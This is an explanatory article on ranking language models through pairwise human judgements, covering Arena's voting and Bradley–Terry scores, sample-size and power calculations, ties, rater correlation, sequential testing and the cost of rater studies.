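# Comparing language models by pairwise judgement: cost, protocols and quality control

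## How models are compared in pairs

In pairwise comparison, a person reads two language models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Combining many such verdicts gives a ranking of the models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a scientific basis in 1927, and statisticians have since applied it to chess players, sports teams and wines.

AI researchers adopted pairwise comparison because the obvious alternative, an exam with an answer key, covers only part of what people use models for. A program can mark a multiple-choice question, but there is no answer key for a short story or a travel plan. Scores on fixed exams can also become less meaningful over time. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that test questions can become contaminated by ending up in models' training data.

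### One comparison from start to finish

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare models for free. In one of several real examples from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that then ran the site, a user asked for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. Arena sends a prompt like this to two models and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The user reads both and can continue the conversation if neither is clearly better. The user then votes with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote.

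A person who compares A and B is a rater, and each verdict they give is one pairwise judgement. A judgement is decisive if the rater picks A or B, but not if they call a tie or answer "both are bad".

Arena hides the models' names so that brand does not influence raters' judgement. Users can also choose the two models themselves, but votes in that mode do not count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

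Order matters too, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect's size, though for a model judge (a language model in the rater's place) and on only 30 pairs. When the experimenters swapped the two answers, the judge kept its verdict on instruction-following in 76.7% of pairs and on writing quality in 83.3%. If one model's answer always came first, such a bias would look like a difference in quality. Randomising the order spreads the effect evenly over both models, so it adds noise to the result without favouring either, although the judge is still biased.

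### Why raters choose instead of scoring

Marks out of ten need a shared standard, because one person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise judgements for Arena because they saw no practical way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric.

A person's standard for giving a particular score also changes over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Of the four buttons voters could choose, only "Both are bad" gives an absolute verdict. Its share of votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared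 within individual voters, although the data identify them only approximately, by network address.

People became harder to please, but their judgements of which answer was better did not shift. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive judgements showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). If people had scored each answer out of ten instead, a model that never changed would probably have seemed to get worse.

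Choosing between two answers discards information about how good each one is. A model can win nine comparisons in ten with poor answers if its opponent's are worse, and the ranking will look the same as if both models' answers had been excellent.

### Win rate and preference margin

Suppose raters give 200 pairwise judgements on models A and B: 90 for A, 60 for B, 30 ties and 20 "both are bad". The 150 judgements that favour one model are decisive. A's win rate is its share of those, 90/150, or 60%. The preference margin, written δ, is the win rate minus one half, so it is 0.10 here and would be zero if raters favoured each model equally often.

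*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site, likewise left ties out of its win rates. When LMSYS later fitted scores to its votes, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which in the example gives A (90 + 15)/180, or 58.3%. This makes A's lead smaller on the same judgements, so a published win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

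### From win rates to a ranking

For two models, the win rate is enough. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and collecting a decent number of judgements on every one is rarely feasible. The usual way round this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (It is a statistical model, in other words an equation, and not a language model.) It gives each competitor a single score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into a predicted win rate:

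P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

If A scores 1,100 and B scores 1,000, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. 10^−0.25 is about 0.562, so A's predicted win rate is 1/1.562, or 64%. In December 2023, LMSYS listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1,217 and Claude-2.1 at 1,118, a similar gap of 99 points.

| Score gap | Predicted win rate | Preference margin δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.014 |
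| 50 | 57.1% | 0.071 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.140 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.260 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.409 |

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change its result. The 400 is a convention from chess, and Arena calls its choice of scale purely cosmetic. Research papers often write the same equation with e in place of 10 and no 400. One unit on that scale is about 174 points on the chess scale.

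Chess is also where Arena got its first scoring method. The Elo system updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people, who improve and decline. LMSYS dropped it in December 2023 on the grounds that most language models stay as they are once released. The Bradley–Terry model takes all the judgements at once and ignores their order, and LMSYS found that this gave more stable scores. It does rely on the models really staying the same. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, and when it separated them they scored 1201 and 1152. By the formula, that gap means the older version should beat the newer one 57% of the time. (LMSYS was careful about this one. A change in who was voting, or in what they asked, could also have produced the gap.)

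The scores make it possible to rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C. A is therefore 200 points above C and should win 76% of their comparisons. Real results rarely fit together this exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed judgements most probable, using the results from every pair. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects the models. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, the data cannot place the two groups relative to each other.

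Ranking language models by a single score assumes that the difference between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other. This may not hold, because preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all of them.

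The gap between two models depends on what people ask them. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, topic by topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and just over 20 points on the score scale. These figures are rough, because they come from 30 prompts per topic and a model judge. For the same two models, GPT-4's overall win rate would be 75% if prompts were split evenly between the two topics, but 58% if one in ten were about game programming and the rest about film recommendations.

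In Arena's first week, with nine models and 4,700 votes, Zheng and colleagues found that scores predicted the observed win rates "relatively well". Chiang and colleagues add that statisticians can still compute sound error bars when the assumption fails. Those error bars describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting line, but they do not show whether a line is a good description.

### Who gives the judgements

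Human judgements come from three kinds of rater. One kind is paid crowd workers, who do small tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researcher picks the prompts and writes the instructions, and can gather many judgements quickly. But workers are paid by the task, so they earn more if they hurry.

Hired experts are slower and harder to find. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge a sample of Arena comparisons. The students did not see the models' names, and they checked facts with a search engine. Each pair took three to five minutes on average, so 160 pairs would take one person between 8 and 13 hours.

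In open voting, unpaid visitors to a public site decide for themselves whether to take part, and they usually choose the prompts too. This brings in very large numbers of judgements on questions people wanted to ask, but the organisers have little control over who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

A model's measured win rate depends on who judges the answers. On the rejudged comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, Arena's voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2%, while two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. The gap between the voters and the first expert is worth more than 100 points on the score scale, even though they judged the same answers. The experts also differed from each other. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, they put GPT-4-Turbo's win rate at 82.5% and 89.4%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the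 extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

Arena is the best-known case of open voting. University researchers, many of them at Berkeley, launched it as Chatbot Arena in April 2023; it became LMArena in 2024 and Arena in January 2026. By January 2024 some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) put the total at just over two million that October. Arena is now a company. Voting is free, but it sells evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so its customers include the kind of firms whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200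 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026). Other sites have used the format for narrower fields. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, which puts comparisons inside programmers' code editors, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature, and introduces its own site for data analysis.

### Where the difficulties lie

Telling closely matched models apart takes many judgements. If two models are 10 rating points apart, the better one wins 51.4% of decisive judgements, a lead of 1.4 percentage points over an even split. With 100 decisive judgements, chance alone typically moves the observed win rate up or down by about 5 percentage points, much more than that lead. Halving this variation takes roughly four times as many judgements, which adds to the cost of reading time.

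Evaluators also ask different questions. Arena offers four buttons and lets visitors decide what "better" means. In the creative-writing study mentioned earlier, reviewers chose from five options, from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", and judged twice, once on following the instructions and once on the quality of the writing. These procedures may produce different win rates even for the same two models, because a win rate depends on the protocol, meaning everything an evaluator fixes before judging starts.

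Raters may vote without reading the answers, and a careless vote is recorded the same way as a considered one. Zhao and colleagues point out that open sites give visitors no particular reason to vote carefully, and that on an open-ended prompt a random vote is hard to distinguish from an honest difference of taste.

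## How many judgements a comparison needs

How many judgements a study needs depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to be able to find.

### From margin to sample size

If two models are equal, each decisive judgement is a coin toss. Over n judgements, the observed win rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for n = 100. It falls within 1.96 standard deviations of 50% about 95% of the time. The usual test finds a difference only when the win rate falls outside that range, which happens for about 5% of equal pairs. This 5% is the significance level, α. With 100 judgements, the win rate must be above 59.8% or below 40.2% for the test to find a difference.

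Now suppose that model A really is better, with a preference margin of δ. Its observed win rate scatters around 0.5 + δ by about the same amount. If A's true win rate sat exactly on the cut-off, half of all studies would land above it and half below, so the power would be only 50%. For 90% power the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond the cut-off:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

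Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ (z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β))² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

The two z values are 1.96 and 1.28, and β is the chance of missing a real difference, here 10%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) presents this textbook formula as a budgeting rule for comparing AI models. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed.

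| Score gap | Predicted win rate | Margin δ | Decisive judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.2597 | 39 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.1401 | 134 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.0715 | 514 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.0287 | 3,180 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.0144 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 0.0072 | 50,700 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 0.0029 | 317,000 |

Studies that do this calculation get similar numbers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether model judges favour their own answers to medical questions, reports that about 114 observations are needed to detect a 65% win rate at the same significance level and power. The formula gives 117. It slightly overestimates the number needed for large margins because lopsided outcomes vary less than evenly split ones.

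An evaluator can save judgements by accepting more risk. At 80% power the constant falls from 2.63 to 1.96, but the study misses one real difference in five. Requiring 1% significance raises the constant from 2.63 to 3.72. These choices affect the number of judgements much less than the margin does.

In the earlier example, A won 90 decisive judgements and B won 60. A's 60% win rate differs significantly from one half, but a margin of 0.10 calls for 263 judgements, and with 150 the power is only about 70%. If A's true win rate is 60%, about three in ten studies of this size would find no significant difference.

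Small studies also overestimate the differences they detect. Suppose two models are 50 points apart, so the better one wins 57.1% of the time. A study with 100 judgements detects this difference about 30% of the time, and only when the observed win rate is at least 60%, because a lower rate would not be statistically significant.

### The top of a leaderboard

The leading models on Arena are much closer together than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings on a Chinese technology news site, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first for text in the week ending 6 September 2026, with 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes, and its Claude Opus 4.6 second, with 1505 ± 4 on 72,099. A two-point gap predicts a win rate of 50.3%. Confirming that gap by direct comparison would take about 317,000 decisive judgements, more than three times the total number of votes the two models had collected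 against all opponents.

That count is only illustrative, because Arena's scores also draw on each model's battles with other models. Near 50%, one point of score corresponds to about 0.00144 of win rate. If a model faced only equally rated opponents whose scores were known exactly, its 95% interval after n decisive votes would be about ±680/√n points. For 27,189 decisive votes that is ±4.1, a little tighter than Arena's ±5, but real votes include ties and the opponents' scores are uncertain too. An interval of ±1 would take more than 460,000 votes for a single model. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the errors are independent, ±5 and ±4 combine to ±6.4, for a gap of 2 points.

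Pooling judgements across pairs works well when the aim is to rank many systems roughly. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) compares 24 music transcription systems, which makes 276 pairs. The study was planned by simulating it at various sizes and counting how often the simulated judgements recovered the ranking. Eighty raters making 30 judgements each were enough to recover it in 90% of simulations. That is fewer than nine judgements per pair, but each system appears in 200 comparisons on average. The final study had 106 raters and 3,180 judgements. The result of such a simulation depends heavily on how far apart the simulated systems are, which an evaluator has to guess in advance.

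The scores at the top of Arena's ranking stayed close through the autumn. For 16–22 November, IT之家 lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 ± 5 from 27,193 votes. It lists the models ranked seventh to tenth within two points of each other. A week later, according to IT之家, the third- and fourth-ranked models both scored 1512.

Arena shows this uncertainty by printing a rank spread next to each model's rank. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above the lower end of the model being ranked. In Arena's table from mid-November, the leader's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No model's interval lay entirely above that range, so the leader's best rank was 1. Two other models had upper ends above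 1516, at 1527 and 1517, so its worst rank was 3.

Fewer votes produce a wider rank spread. Two models in the same table scored 1485, but the one with 43,925 votes had a rank spread of 13–34, and the one with 3,995 votes had a spread of 9–50.

Arena uses a cautious rule that calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. The fourth-placed model had a spread of 3–10, so it counts as tied with the leader because both could be third, even though its score interval ended at 1513, below the leader's lower end of 1516. Some caution is reasonable in a table of more than 300 models, because testing every pair at 5% significance would produce more than two thousand false differences if all the models were equally good.

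### How close real pairs are

Lee, an independent researcher, asked how often real comparisons fall into the part of the table that requires many judgements. The main data are 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgements. For each pair, Lee repeatedly drew n judgements at random from the pair's votes, tested each sample against an even split, and recorded how often the test found a difference. Repeating this for different values of n gives a detectability curve, which shows how power grows with the number of judgements. For margins around 0.04, the curve climbs slowly. The test often finds no difference with several hundred judgements, and the formula gives about 1,600 for 90% power.

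Most of the 34 pairs were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.321 (a win rate of 82%), which takes 26 judgements to detect. But six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgements to detect with 90% power. Lee treats 500 as the upper end of a typical Arena budget for one pair, so studies of such pairs would often fail to detect that one model is better.

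Six pairs out of 34 is weak evidence for a general rate. The 95% interval on that share is about 8% to 34%, and even that assumes the pairs are independent, although the same models appear in several of them. Lee also resampled the pairs to see how stable the margins were. The tenth-percentile margin was 0.082 but could plausibly have been between 0.057, which would require about 800 judgements, and 0.186, which would require 76.

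Another weakness of detectability curves is that they treat the observed margin as the true one. Two identical models compared on 200 judgements will typically show a margin of about 0.03 by chance. If someone resamples those votes in ever larger numbers, the curve will approach certainty of detecting a difference that doesn't exist.

Pairs of today's leading models are usually close. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of 70 points, and Arena's mid-November table, in the version that leaves out ties, lists 49 models within 70 points of the top. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts a margin of 0.10 or less for all 1,176 pairs among them.

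Code seems to be no easier to judge than chat. BigCodeArena lets raters run the programs that the models write, and Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 27 of its 66 pairs. The median margin among those 27 was 0.049, which requires about 1,100 judgements. The 27-in-66 share is also rough, because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive judgements. With ten judgements, two identical models show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time, and pairs with large true margins can show one of 0.10 or less.

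### What a fixed set of prompts changes

Unlike Arena, the older benchmark MT-Bench uses a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks, and several people judge the answers to each one. Lee argues that such a set makes differences easier to detect, because the same model wins more consistently from one prompt to the next. For pairs of models that appear in both datasets, Lee calculated a win rate for each prompt and measured how much it varied between prompts. The variance was typically about 1.5 times as large on Arena as on MT-Bench (0.102 against 0.066).

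Part of that contrast comes from how the data are built. More than 99.9% of Arena prompts occur only once for a given pair of models. The win rate on such a prompt is either 0 or 100%, so all the scatter counts as variation between prompts, including ordinary disagreement between people. On MT-Bench, Lee could separate out some of that disagreement as variation within prompts (0.015, against 0.000 on Arena). Adding the two parts together gives 0.102 against 0.081, a ratio of about 1.3. The ratio is rough because the parts are medians.

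Lee's evidence on whether margins are wider on MT-Bench than on Arena is mixed. When Lee drew samples of 50 judgements per pair, the typical MT-Bench pair was 6.6 standard errors from an even split and the typical Arena pair was 3.9. But among the pairs in the main analysis, MT-Bench had the smaller median margin (0.285 against 0.321). Three of its 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, about the same share as on Arena. The median margin of those three was 0.037, which takes about 1,900 judgements to detect. Fifteen pairs are too few to settle whether MT-Bench separates models better.

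The general idea is still sound, since some prompts separate two models much better than others. Based on GPT-4's win rates against Llama-2-70b-chat, given earlier, it would take about a dozen judgements to show the difference on Python game programming and about 2,400 on film recommendations. An evaluator who used just the programming prompts would quickly get a reliable answer, but only about game programming.

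Lee describes this as a trade-off between coverage and separability. He warns against planning an open-ended study from margins measured on a curated benchmark, since those margins may be too optimistic. Lee also proves that when differences are spread evenly across prompt types, no way of dividing the judgements does much better than proportional allocation.

### Ties

These counts include only decisive judgements, but raters also spend time on ties. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs, and 21.1% among those with margins of 0.10 or less. Ties are therefore most common among close pairs, which already need the most judgements. At a tie rate of 21.1%, an evaluator who wants 506 decisive judgements has to collect about 640. Arena's recent tie rate is even higher. In mid-November, excluding ties reduced the second-placed model's votes by 24%, from 20,779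 to 15,792.

Counting each tie as half a win does not recover the loss. In the earlier example, with 30 ties beside the 150 decisive judgements, it lowers A's margin from 0.10 to 0.083. But a half-vote also adds less noise than a win or a loss, and the two effects cancel. With or without the half-votes, 90% power takes about 315 judgements in total, of which 263 are decisive. (Lee reports that half-votes raise the requirement by about 60% for the closer pairs. That increase matches putting the smaller margin into a formula that assumes every vote is a full win or loss, so it probably overstates the cost.)

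In Arena's two tables, leaving ties out widens the gap between second and fourth place from 15 points to 21, but it also widens the intervals from ±5 and ±6 to ±7 and ±8.

Another option is to accept only A or B as an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns 10% of Arena's ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps is decisive. These votes have counted towards the rankings since May 2026, and the extra volume narrows the intervals. But people who saw no difference may have skipped the vote, in which case their time still produced no judgement.

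### Correlated judgements

The formula assumes that judgements are independent. This assumption fails if one person judges thirty pairs of answers and always prefers the longer one, because the thirtieth judgement then adds little to the first twenty-nine. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the judgements within a group are, such as those made by one person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements from different groups, and 1 if they are identical.

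If all n judgements belong to one group, the variance of the observed win rate is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent judgements. Lee sets this variance equal to that of n₀ independent judgements and solves for n:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

For a margin of 0.05, n₀ is 1,051. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the number of judgements needed to 1,174. At 0.001 the denominator is negative, so no number of judgements is enough, because averaging doesn't remove the error they all share.

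Judgements usually fall into many small groups, such as one group per rater. If each rater gives m judgements, and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is ρ, the comparison needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were all independent. Suppose 40 raters each judge 30 pairs of answers from the same two models, with ρ = 0.05. The factor is 2.45, so their 1,200 judgements are equivalent to about 490 independent ones. Collecting one judgement from each of 1,200 raters would avoid this loss, but the evaluator would have to recruit and instruct thirty times as many people.

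Lee checked the Arena data for correlation within prompts and found that accounting for it changed the standard errors by less than 0.1%. Almost every prompt occurred only once, so such correlation could have little effect. The check does not cover visitors who vote many times.

### Pilot studies

To use the formula, an evaluator needs to know the margin, which the study is meant to measure. Lee proposes a pilot in which the evaluator collects 30 to 100 decisive judgements, estimates δ from them, and calculates n. If the evaluator can afford n judgements, the full study goes ahead. If not, the evaluator either moves to a more focused set of prompts or reports the comparison as underpowered, meaning too small to detect the difference. A non-significant result should not be taken as evidence that the models are equally good.

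In Lee's example, one model wins 28 of 50 pilot judgements. The estimated margin is 0.06, so the full study needs about 731 judgements.

A pilot of 50 judgements is too small to support such a precise number. With 28 wins out of 50, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 42% to 69%. If the true win rate is 69%, about 74 judgements are enough. If it is 51%, the study needs more than 26,000, and if it is 42%, the other model is better. Two identical models would produce a split at least this uneven in about half of all pilots of this size.

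Errors in the pilot carry over into the full study. Suppose the true win rate is 56%. About one pilot in four will estimate it at 62% or higher, which implies a full study of at most 182 judgements. A study of that size has less than a 40% chance of detecting the difference. In about one pilot in six, the wrong model will come out ahead.

Pilots are more useful for sorting easy comparisons from hard ones. Among Arena pairs that went on to collect at least 200 judgements, Lee found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the margin after the first 50 and the final margin. The correlation is partly due to overlap, since the final margin includes those 50 judgements. If a model wins 42 of its first 50 judgements, the evaluator hardly needs a larger study. If it wins 28, the comparison is probably hard, but the evaluator can't yet tell how hard it is.

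A safer starting point is the smallest difference that would matter. If a company would switch models only for a win rate of at least 55%, it needs 1,051 decisive judgements whatever the pilot shows. When the budget is already fixed, the same formula gives the margin the study can detect, about 1.62/√n, which means a win rate of 73% with 50 judgements and 57% with 500. Lee recommends reporting this margin next to the win rate, so that readers can see what "no significant difference" rules out.

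### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An evaluator could also skip the forecast and collect judgements until the answer is clear, but not with the ordinary test, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. An evaluator who tests two equal models at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference about 19% of the time.

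*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. It works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on model A before each judgement. With a bet sized for a 60% win rate, a win for A multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the models are equal, these bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The evaluator bets a separate stake on model B in the same way. Stopping when either stake reaches 40 therefore keeps the risk of declaring a winner between equal models at 5% or less.

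If A's true win rate is 60% and the bet matches that rate, A's stake reaches 40 after roughly 190 judgements on average, compared with 263 for the fixed design. In practice nobody knows the true win rate, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues adjust the bet as judgements come in.

The saving does not change how quickly the number of judgements grows as the gap between the models narrows. For a gap of two points, a comparison still needs more than 200,000 judgements on average. If the models are equal, both stakes may stay below 40 indefinitely, so the evaluator still has to set a maximum number of judgements in advance.

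## What judgements cost and how to spend a fixed budget

The budget usually determines that maximum. An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose how many pairs of models to compare, how many judgements to buy for each pair, and which prompts to use.

### What goes into the bill

The cost of a study is roughly:

cost = pairs of models × judgements per pair × minutes per judgement × pay per minute + answers + set-up

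"Answers" is the cost of running the models on the prompts. "Set-up" covers writing the instructions and recruiting and training the raters.

The evaluator has to pay for more judgements than the power calculation gives, because some will be ties, some will come from raters whose work is later discarded, and some will be spent on gold questions, which are items with a known verdict used to test the raters. Lee's example needed 731 decisive judgements for a margin of 0.06. Suppose 21.1% of judgements are ties, which is Lee's median for close pairs. Suppose also that the evaluator discards 10% of the work and makes 5% of the items gold questions (both shares are guesses). The evaluator then pays for 731/(0.789 × 0.90 × 0.95), or about 1,084 judgements, which is about 48% more than 731.

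The time per judgement depends on what raters have to read. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena answers took three to five minutes a pair, including fact-checking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 51 practising lawyers on AI-written legal documents and found a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. That median is probably too low for most studies, because each lawyer compared all three pairings of the same three documents and had already seen both documents by the last comparison.

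A median is also a poor basis for a budget, because the evaluator pays for the slow judgements too. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores using a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached), at a median of 4.73 minutes per score. At the median times for comparisons and scores, the work would have taken about 170 hours. It took 242 hours, excluding 56 records of more than half an hour.

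Judges' pay varies far more than the time they take. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and the time of lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125. They valued all the lawyers' time at $48,500, although many worked unpaid. The two rates imply that the large firms' lawyers supplied about 9% of the hours and 43% of the value. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), the company's summary of the project, gives a total of roughly $242,000, which is what 242 hours would cost if every lawyer charged $1,000 an hour.

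At these two rates, a five-minute judgement costs $83 or about $10. At an assumed crowd-worker rate of $15 an hour, it costs $1.25.

Generating ordinary chat answers adds little to the total cost. If each answer costs one cent, ten models can answer the same 731 prompts for $73, and those answers cover all 45 pairs of models. If every judgement uses a new prompt, the 32,895 comparisons need 65,790 answers, which cost about $660. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that tasks with very long inputs have made answers substantially more expensive. If a long task costs $5 per answer, the same two designs cost about $37,000 and $329,000.

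Training affects how many judgements each rater should give. Judgements from the same rater are correlated, so each extra one adds less information, but every new rater needs training first. If training takes T minutes, a judgement takes c minutes and the correlation is ρ, the number per rater that takes the least total time for a given precision is √(T(1 − ρ)/(cρ)). An hour of training, five-minute judgements and ρ = 0.05 give about 15. With ten models, an evaluator can get more information from each rater by never showing them the same pair of models twice, which allows up to 45 judgements. This doesn't remove every shared error, since a rater who always prefers longer answers will still favour the wordier models.

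Open voting avoids paying judges, but the host still pays for the website, the staff who filter votes and the models' answers, including those shown to visitors who leave without voting. With illustrative figures of one cent per answer and one vote per ten comparisons, each vote costs 20 cents in answers alone, because each comparison needs two answers. Votes are also spread across many pairs of models. On a site that drew pairs evenly from 300 models, pairs among ten particular models would make up about one comparison in a thousand, so a host who wants to know about those ten has to draw them more often.

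### Pairwise judgements against rubric scores

An evaluator could also have raters score each answer separately against a rubric. Yang and colleagues compared this method with pairwise judgement on 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents of excellent, good and intermediate quality on points such as precision and depth of analysis, so the intended order was known in advance. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, and no lawyer used both on the same task.

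Pairwise judgements recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, averaged 0.908 across tasks for pairwise judgements and 0.150 for rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

Individual comparisons were often wrong, despite the correlation of 0.908. A lawyer picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores (counting ties as half right). The correlation is high because it pools about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task. If each judgement is right two times in three, the majority of 17 is right more than nine times in ten.

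Pooling helps rubric scores only if the criteria pick up differences in quality. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different quality levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, though a better rubric might have produced fewer. Unlike a pairwise verdict, even a weak rubric shows which criteria a document failed.

Length confounds this result, because the document from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had the weaker document in each pair rewritten to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs with the rewritten documents. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

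To separate the two influences, Yang and colleagues assume that length raises the excellent document's win rate when that document is longer by as much as it lowers it when the document is shorter. Half the drop, 13.3 percentage points, is then associated with length, which is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The remaining 7.0 points are about 34% of the advantage, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57%. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal document may cover more of what matters.

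The budget depends heavily on the size of the margin. A margin of 0.203 takes about 64 judgements to detect, and a margin of 0.07 takes about 537. A study can seem to need few judgements because raters are responding to something easy to see.

The time saved also depends on the number of documents. Three documents need three comparisons or three rubric scores. Ten documents need ten scores but make 45 pairs, so at the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair would take 86 minutes and scoring every document would take 47. With a set this large, pairwise judgement saves time only if the evaluator can leave out many of the pairs.

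### A budget for ten models

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare ten models and detect a margin of 0.06 in any pair. They can compare all 45 pairs, or choose one model as a baseline and compare the other nine with it. The table assumes 731 decisive judgements per pair and five minutes per judgement. Its last three columns include the ties, discarded work and gold questions assumed above, but not answers or set-up.

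| Design | Pairs | Decisive judgements | Hours for these | Hours with extras | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 32,895 | 2,740 | 4,060 | $61,000 | $508,000 |
| One baseline | 9 | 6,579 | 550 | 810 | $12,200 | $102,000 |

Even without the extras, comparing all pairs would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The baseline design takes a fifth as much work, but it compares some pairs less well than others.

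### One baseline or all pairs

Suppose A and B have each been compared with the baseline, R, in 731 decisive judgements, but never with each other. The evaluator can estimate the gap between A and B by subtracting B's lead over R from A's. But both leads contain random error, and their variances add. If the three models are similar in strength, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 366 direct judgements between A and B. For a margin of 0.06, the power falls from 90% to about 63%. Restoring 90% power takes twice as many judgements on every pair, or 13,158 in all.

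A weak baseline makes two models much harder to tell apart, because both beat it nearly every time. If A would win 56% of direct comparisons with B, it is about 42 points ahead on the score scale. Against a baseline 400 points below B, B should win 90.9% of the time and A 92.7%. Telling those two win rates apart takes about 4,800 judgements on each model, compared with 731 for a direct comparison.

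The evaluator can get more precision from the same 6,579 judgements by spreading them over all 45 pairs, about 146 on each, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The estimated gap between A and B then uses 146 direct judgements and eight indirect comparisons, one through each of the other models. Each indirect comparison combines two sets of 146 judgements, and because their errors add, it is as informative as about 73 direct judgements. The total is equivalent to 146 + 8 × 73, or about 730, direct judgements. For ten models of similar strength, every pair gets the precision that the baseline design gives only to the nine pairs containing the baseline.

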